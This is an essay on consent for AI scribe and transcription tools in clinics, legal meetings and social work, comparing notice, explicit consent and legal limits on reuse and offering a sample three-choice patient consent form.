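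Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so a lawyer who adds a notetaker without asking puts the client's right at risk. Often, though, the client brings the software. In the New York State Bar Association's *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege*, a lawyer asks what rules apply when clients record the lawyer, and worries that the transcripts could become evidence. In its opinion, which also covers tools that clients choose, the New York City Bar tells lawyers to warn about the risks to confidentiality and privilege.

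When the client is a company, the privilege belongs to the company, not to the employee on the call. A sales manager whose personal notetaker joins a meeting with the company's lawyers probably has no authority to waive it. But the transcript would still be on the vendor's servers, and the software might email it to everyone invited, as Otter did in Ontario. If one of them worked for another business, the company might have to argue in court that the disclosure was accidental and that it acted quickly to undo the mistake.

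### Social workers' records

Social workers also use AI transcription, often on visits to people who have little choice about the conversation. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed social workers at councils in England and Scotland. One described an AI summary that indicated a client had suicidal thoughts, though the client had not mentioned suicide.

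A social worker who reads the draft carefully can delete such a sentence. If it stays in, other professionals may rely on it when they decide what support someone gets or whether a child is safe at home. The person concerned therefore has an interest in whether the record is accurate, as well as in who hears the audio.

Consent is difficult here even for the people in the room. A mother under investigation for neglect may worry that refusing the recording will make her look uncooperative. She would normally decide about her young child's privacy, but when the child is describing what happens at home, her interests and the child's may conflict. The social worker could ask an older child directly, but a child who wants to please the social worker may find it no easier to refuse than a patient does with a doctor.

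Much of the conversation may also be about people who are absent. A grandmother might tell the social worker that the child's father drinks and has threatened to hurt himself. She can consent to being recorded, but not on his behalf. If the software wrongly records his threat as a suicide attempt, he is the person most likely to spot the mistake, but he may not know that the record exists.

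## What meaningful consent would require

Consent forms don't help people who are discussed in a recorded conversation but never given a form, such as a father whom a grandmother describes to a social worker. People who do receive a form may sign it without reading it, feel unable to refuse, or find out later that the vendor has changed what it does with recordings. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers draw different conclusions from these problems. Some think an AI scribe needs only a notice, others want a stricter kind of consent, and a third group would limit what companies may do with recordings, whatever people sign.

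### The case for notice

Several doctors in the New York study saw the scribe as ordinary office technology. According to Lawrence and colleagues, one internist called it a tool "just used for documentation", and some clinicians asked why they needed consent for it. Hospitals already send patients' records to outside companies that host their software without asking each patient first. As Gerke and Simon argue, American informed consent law probably does not require doctors to disclose the scribe. NHS England asks doctors to notify patients rather than get their explicit consent.

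Asking for consent less often has an advantage. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) warns that people who must consent to everything are less likely to take consent seriously when it matters. Although he is highly critical of privacy notices, he would accept one where the risk is low.

The risk of an AI scribe is probably not low, since it can keep the patient's exact words and her husband's voice, which a doctor's keyboard does not. Treating the scribe as ordinary equipment also gives doctors little reason to learn about it because, as Gerke and Simon point out, doctors have less incentive to find out about risks they have no duty to disclose. A patient whose doctor can't answer basic questions about the scribe may doubt the doctor's competence in other things.

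### The case for explicit consent

Sara Geoghegan of EPIC, in *The Mercury News* (2026), wants hospitals to ask for consent separately from other paperwork and more than once, and to let patients withdraw it. According to Lawrence and colleagues' summary, Cohen, Ritzman and Cahill argue in *Ambient Listening* (2025) that patients need to know what the recording involves, how others will use their data and that they can opt out. They also think an AI scribe may be inappropriate for some conversations, such as one about violence by a partner. A doctor who followed their advice would leave the scribe off in those visits without asking.

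The two-step proposal from New York and the Illinois therapy law are practical versions of this position. The position works well for the recording itself, because most people know what being recorded means, but less well for what happens to the data afterward. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge the risks a company poses, he would have to question its engineers and read its contracts with other companies. A patient deciding whether to let a vendor train on a transcript would need much the same information, and might have five minutes in a waiting room to absorb it.

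Stricter consent requirements can weaken privacy. European law requires websites to ask before they use most tracking cookies, and Solove argues that people click "accept" mainly to get rid of the banner. The company then has documented consent and may treat that as permission to do more with the data than if it had never asked. An AI scribe vendor could treat ticked consent boxes the same way.

### The case for limiting reuse by rule

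Solove thinks most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction and wants the law to stop pretending otherwise. What he calls murky consent would give a company only a weak licence, which people could revoke. The company would also have four duties:

- obtain consent by methods that become more demanding as the risk rises
- respect people's reasonable expectations about their data
- put their interests before its own
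- avoid unreasonable risks to them and to society.

Solove gives AI training as one example. He argues that if people would not reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, a sentence about it in a privacy notice should not be enough, even if they tick a box to accept the notice. The company would need actual consent, which he thinks is very hard to obtain, or another legal basis.

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how, once enough people agree to share their data, one person's refusal hardly affects what a company can infer about them. This would remain a problem even if everyone understood every consent form. Target studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for the same pattern among its other customers to identify those who were probably pregnant but hadn't told the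 company. A scribe vendor could similarly learn from consenting patients how people with early dementia talk, then detect the same signs in patients who had refused to let it train on their visits.

The same article contrasts data collection with medical research, where an ethics board has usually judged a study worthwhile before anyone asks patients for their consent. In most commercial uses of data, consent is the only protection rather than one of several.

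The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that people consent to an action as it is described to them, and that their consent does not carry over to other descriptions, even closely related ones. A patient who agrees to "a tool that helps me write my notes" has not agreed to "a company storing your voice for 90 days", although both may describe the same visit. This fits the New York result. The patients who accepted the brief description and declined the longer one were not necessarily being inconsistent, because they were answering different questions.

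O'Neill proposes a two-stage process in which the public would first approve the system for collecting and using data, and individuals would then consent to a limited number of specific things within it. People would also need a simple way to check that their data is handled as they agreed. Iceland used a two-stage process for its national genetic database, though critics objected to how it ran the public stage. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of informed consent but finds her alternative inadequate, arguing that her own principle of autonomy cannot show why coercion is wrong.

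Rules have drawbacks too. Solove himself does not want the government to decide every use of data, since some people are happy to exchange theirs for a benefit. He also wants companies to be permanently unsure whether their use of data is valid, so that they will be careful, but a hospital's lawyers would find that hard to write into a contract. His argument that consent requests overwhelm people applies less to scribes than to websites. He is writing about people who deal with thousands of organisations, whereas a patient might encounter two or three scribes in a year and so has more room to make a real decision about each.

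### What biobanks have learned

Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data, have long had to ask people to consent to research that nobody has planned yet. Many rely on broad consent, in which participants agree to future research in general, on the understanding that safeguards such as ethics review are in place. UK Biobank has used this model successfully, according to *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*.

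Broad consent can be too vague to satisfy a regulator. *Dynamic Consent* recounts how Sweden's data protection authority temporarily suspended a biobank called LifeGene, after many people had joined, because it thought the consent did not describe the research well enough. A vendor's request to use recordings "to improve our products" is at least as vague, and there is usually no ethics review to make up for it.

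The main alternative is dynamic consent, in which participants use an online platform to follow the research and change their choices over time. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, Italy, has worked this way since it began in 2011, according to *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reports that only 22 of the CHRIS study's roughly 13,000 participants changed their choices between 2011 and 2018. It reports similar stability in an Australian genetic screening project, where about 80% of participants agreed to share their data.

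These results suggest that researchers can offer people a choice and still have enough data. But people who leave their choices unchanged may no longer be content with them. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites research in which participants' initial preferences did not reliably predict their later opinions. Someone who has changed their mind may never log in, and the Australian researchers note that people are more likely to review their decisions when prompted.

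The Australian project also found that 82% of people overall agreed to share data for health and medical research, compared with 32% of those in couples who had enquired about data. The researchers think these couples were already worried and would have restricted sharing anyway. That is plausible, but it means a high rate of agreement may partly reflect how few people ask.

Unlike biobank volunteers, who came to contribute to research, patients recorded by a scribe came because they were ill. They may therefore be less willing to share their data and less interested in managing their choices on a website. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns that repeated requests can cause consent fatigue even among volunteers. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* argues that dynamic consent probably gives people less control than asking them separately about each study. For scribes, the most useful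 idea to borrow is probably to offer patients a few separate choices that they can change later.

### A sample consent form

The form below offers three such choices. It is written for a clinic whose contract lets the vendor train only on transcripts from patients who have agreed. The clinic would send the form a few days before the visit, and the doctor would confirm only the answer about recording.

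> [Clinic] would like to use [company]'s AI scribe to help your doctor write the note of your visit. You can say no to any question without giving a reason. A blank answer means no. **Recording.** May we record your visit? Our app will send the voices of everyone in the room to [company], whose software writes a transcript and a draft note for your doctor to check. You can ask us to stop at any time. (Yes / No) **Retention.** May we keep the recording and transcript for 60 days, so that you or your doctor can check the note against them? A court could order us to hand them over while we have them. If you say no, we will delete both when your doctor signs the note. (Yes / No) **Training.** May [company] use your transcript to train its AI models? It would keep a separate copy without names and other identifying details, but someone might still recognise you. Your doctor does not need this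 to write the note. You can change your mind within 60 days. After that, we cannot remove what the models have learned from you. (Yes / No) We will ask you again before we or [company] use your recording or transcript for anything else.

The form has about 210 words, while the privacy policies of the 20 most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018, according to a study that Solove cites. A patient could accept the AI scribe but refuse to let the recording be used for training, which a single question does not allow. Someone in a dispute with their doctor could keep the recording long enough to check the note, and someone worried about a custody case could have the clinic delete it as soon as the doctor signs the note.

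Nobody has tested this form, and splitting the decision into three may affect the answers. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes studies in which the number of options affected participants' choices. A patient might agree to recording but refuse training because that feels like a reasonable compromise. Solove cites an experiment in which people who had more privacy options regretted their choices more. Three questions still seem manageable, though ten would probably be too many.

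### If the vendor changes its practices

Suppose a patient agrees to the recording in March, and in September the vendor starts using old transcripts to develop a tool for insurers. On O'Neill's account, the patient's consent does not cover this. The clinic promises on the form to ask the patient again, but the vendor holds the transcripts.

Only the contract between the clinic and the vendor can make the consent form's promise to patients reliable. The contract could bar the vendor from applying new terms to old recordings and require it to tell the clinic before any new use. It should also bind any company that later buys the vendor. Without these clauses, better wording on the form would make the promise more convincing, but the clinic still couldn't keep it.

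Solove explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, treats a broken promise in a privacy notice as a deceptive practice. This helps only if the promise was specific, and a vendor that reserves the right to "improve its services" has promised very little.

Someone also has to decide which changes are big enough to require new consent, a question *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* raises about new research uses. If the clinic wrote to patients whenever the vendor moved to a new server, patients would soon stop reading the messages. A sensible rule would be to ask again before a recording is used for a new purpose or sent to a new organisation. Patients would probably expect the software to get better at spelling drug names, but not expect the vendor to use their recordings in a product for insurers. The clinic's privacy office could decide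 when new consent is needed, preferably with some patients involved. The vendor should not decide, because it benefits from finding that nothing important has changed.

### Withdrawing after a model has learned from the data

The form can tell patients that they cannot withdraw their data from a trained model. Lawrence and colleagues recommend explaining such limits before patients agree. But a warning does not give patients the right to change their minds, which EPIC considers part of consent.

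A waiting period would preserve some of that right. If the vendor had to hold each transcript for 60 days before training on it, a patient who withdrew in that time could have it removed before it was used. The CHRIS participants who changed their choices did so a median of 18 days after consenting, so a 60-day wait would have been long enough for at least half of them. That median comes from only 22 people, and some patients will not hear about the training until much later.

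The vendor must also be able to find the transcript after removing the patient's name. HIPAA allows the clinic to give each de-identified transcript a random code and keep the list that links the codes to patients. When a patient withdraws, the clinic can send the vendor the code without revealing who the patient is. Anyone who stole both the list and the transcripts could identify the patients, so the clinic could destroy the list once the 60 days were over.

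*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, proposed making data easier to remove after training by splitting it into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. With 20 parts, removing one patient's transcript would mean retraining one model instead of all 20. But developers do not usually build large language models this way, and models trained on less data may be less accurate. A clinic should not promise patients this kind of removal unless its vendor can show that it works.

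Regulators can also order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that it had misled those users. The threat of such an order could deter a scribe vendor from training on recordings without permission. It would not help a patient who agreed freely and later regretted it, since a regulator is unlikely to order a model deleted because one person changed their mind.

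### Relatives, children and patients who cannot decide

The form mentions "everyone in the room", but only the patient answers it, so the doctor has to ask anyone else aloud, as clinicians did in the pilot that *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes. This is easy when a husband comes to an appointment but much harder in intensive care, where relatives and specialists may join a discussion halfway through, according to *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*. A visible light would at least show newcomers that the scribe was on, and *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* recommends such indicators along with visible pause controls.

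Asking the patient for consent cannot protect people who are discussed but absent. O'Neill discusses a similar problem with genetic tests, which can reveal that a patient's parent or twin has the same condition. Giving relatives a veto would stop patients from learning about their own health. Likewise, a woman should not need her brother's permission to tell her doctor how his drinking affects her. The brother does not need a veto over the recording, but his interests are a good reason to keep his story out of the training data. The contract could require the vendor to remove details about relatives or exclude transcripts that are largely about someone else. The patient's consent should not override that requirement.

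A parent can reasonably agree to the recording of a young child's visit, as they do to most other parts of the child's care. Training a model on that recording is different because it doesn't help with the visit, and the child can't undo it later. The default should be not to train on children's visits. If a vendor needs children's voices to make the scribe more accurate for children, it could recruit families for a study with ethics review, and ask older children as well as their parents.

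Teenagers need a separate rule for confidential visits. A mother might agree to recording and to 60 days' retention before her 16-year-old daughter sees the doctor alone about contraception. Her consent should not cover that conversation, especially if it would help her obtain the recording. Where the law lets a teenager consent to the care, the teenager should also be the one to complete the recording consent form.

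Some adults also lack the capacity to consent, for example because of dementia or delirium, as a junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out. Under the sample form, a blank answer means no, so the hospital would leave the scribe off. That protects these patients' privacy but could deny them any benefit from a more attentive doctor. Whoever lawfully makes their medical decisions could agree to the recording. It is much harder to justify someone else agreeing to the training, since the patient gains nothing from it at the time.

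### Refusing someone whose help you need

O'Neill observes that patients are often weak and distressed when they have to decide, and surrounded by knowledgeable people "whom they very much do not want to offend". Reassurance on a form may not make it easier to refuse. In Gerke and Simon's hypothetical case, the consent form promised that declining would not interfere with care during a normal visit, but XY still gave in when the doctor asked about it.

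XY needed a doctor who accepted the answer. If patients answer the form at home, the doctor only needs to see that the scribe is off for that visit. Staff should not ask patients why they refused, or mention that most people agree. The clinic also has to make sure that its doctors can still work without the scribe and have enough time to type. A doctor who is running late will find it hard to hide that a refusal is inconvenient, however carefully the clinic words its form.

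Patients should be able to change their answer in either direction, but clinics should handle the two changes differently. If a patient who has agreed to recording asks the doctor to stop, the doctor should stop immediately. If a patient who has refused agrees after talking to the doctor, it is harder to know whether the explanation persuaded them or they felt pressured. The clinic could reduce this doubt by having doctors accept a change from no to yes only when the patient raises the subject.

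The doctor should never be the one to ask patients for permission to train AI on their recordings. A patient may want to please the doctor, and would probably find it easier to refuse the vendor, with whom they have no such relationship. The clinic should also not make training a condition of using the scribe, since patients who wanted the doctor's full attention would then have to let the vendor train on their data to get it.

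### The time it takes to explain

If a doctor spent three minutes explaining the scribe to each of 20 patients a day, the explanations would take an hour, about as much time as the scribe saves, based on the American Medical Association's article on Kaiser's pilot. But the Toronto study's estimate of two to five minutes was for new patients. If four of the 20 were new to the scribe and the doctor needed only ten seconds to confirm each of the others' answers, the total would be about 15 minutes.

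Sending the form in advance would reduce this further. The sample form takes about a minute and a half to read aloud at a normal speed, and most patients could read it faster themselves. But patients can read a form without understanding it. In the CHRIS study, participants receive a brochure at home, watch a nine-minute film at the study centre and can then ask questions, according to *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study*. Few clinics could do that before a routine appointment. Clinics could offer an optional film, but the patients who skip it may be the ones who most need it.

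Doctors should confirm consent to recording at every visit, even if patients have already agreed for the year, because patients can forget that they agreed. Solove describes how Netflix persuaded Congress to let people agree once to share everything they watched for up to two years, instead of deciding about each video. This was convenient, but people could forget about it and share a film they would rather have kept private. Consent to AI training is less urgent, so clinics could save time by asking about it once a year and reminding patients that they can change their answer.

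The quickest way to shorten the form is to rule out some uses. If the contract prohibited the vendor from training on patients' conversations, the clinic could replace the longest question with a short statement that nobody will use the transcript for training. This is a practical advantage of O'Neill's two stages, because each patient has less to work out alone when the public or the hospital settles more in advance.

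### What the form needs behind it

The sample form solves only part of each problem. The table shows what wording can do and what has to come from elsewhere.

| Problem | What the form can do | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes its practices | List the uses the patient has agreed to | A contract that bars new uses of old recordings |
| The patient withdraws after training | State the deadline | A waiting period, and a way to find the transcript |
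| Relatives are in the room | Mention that the app records them | A doctor who asks them and can pause the recording |
| The patient talks about absent people | Nothing for the absent people | A law or contract that keeps them out of training data |
| The patient is a child | Record the parent's answer | A default of no training |
| The patient finds it hard to refuse | Explain that refusing is allowed | A scribe that is off by default, and a doctor who can manage without it |
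| The doctor has little time | Be short | Notice before the visit, and fewer uses to ask about |

A hospital that chooses these contracts and defaults can drop them when it wants a cheaper scribe, and patients may never know. Only the law can require every hospital to keep them, and HIPAA does not. A new law could require the patient's agreement even for de-identified copies and let patients or a regulator enforce that requirement.

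Each of the three positions suits a different part of the problem. Explicit consent is the best standard for making the recording, because patients understand the question and the doctor can act on the answer immediately. Notice is enough for routine matters that patients would expect, such as the vendor updating its software. Training on the recordings should require both the patient's consent and the approval of an outside committee, which would have to find the project worthwhile and its safeguards adequate, as ethics boards do for medical research.

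Vendors would probably object that such a system is slow and leaves them with too few recordings. Recruiting volunteers is more expensive than using patients' visits, but Abridge had 10,000 hours of conversations from consenting patients by 2020. If vendors need more than that, they could explain to a committee why volunteers are not enough and offer patients something in return, such as a cheaper scribe for the clinics that treat them.
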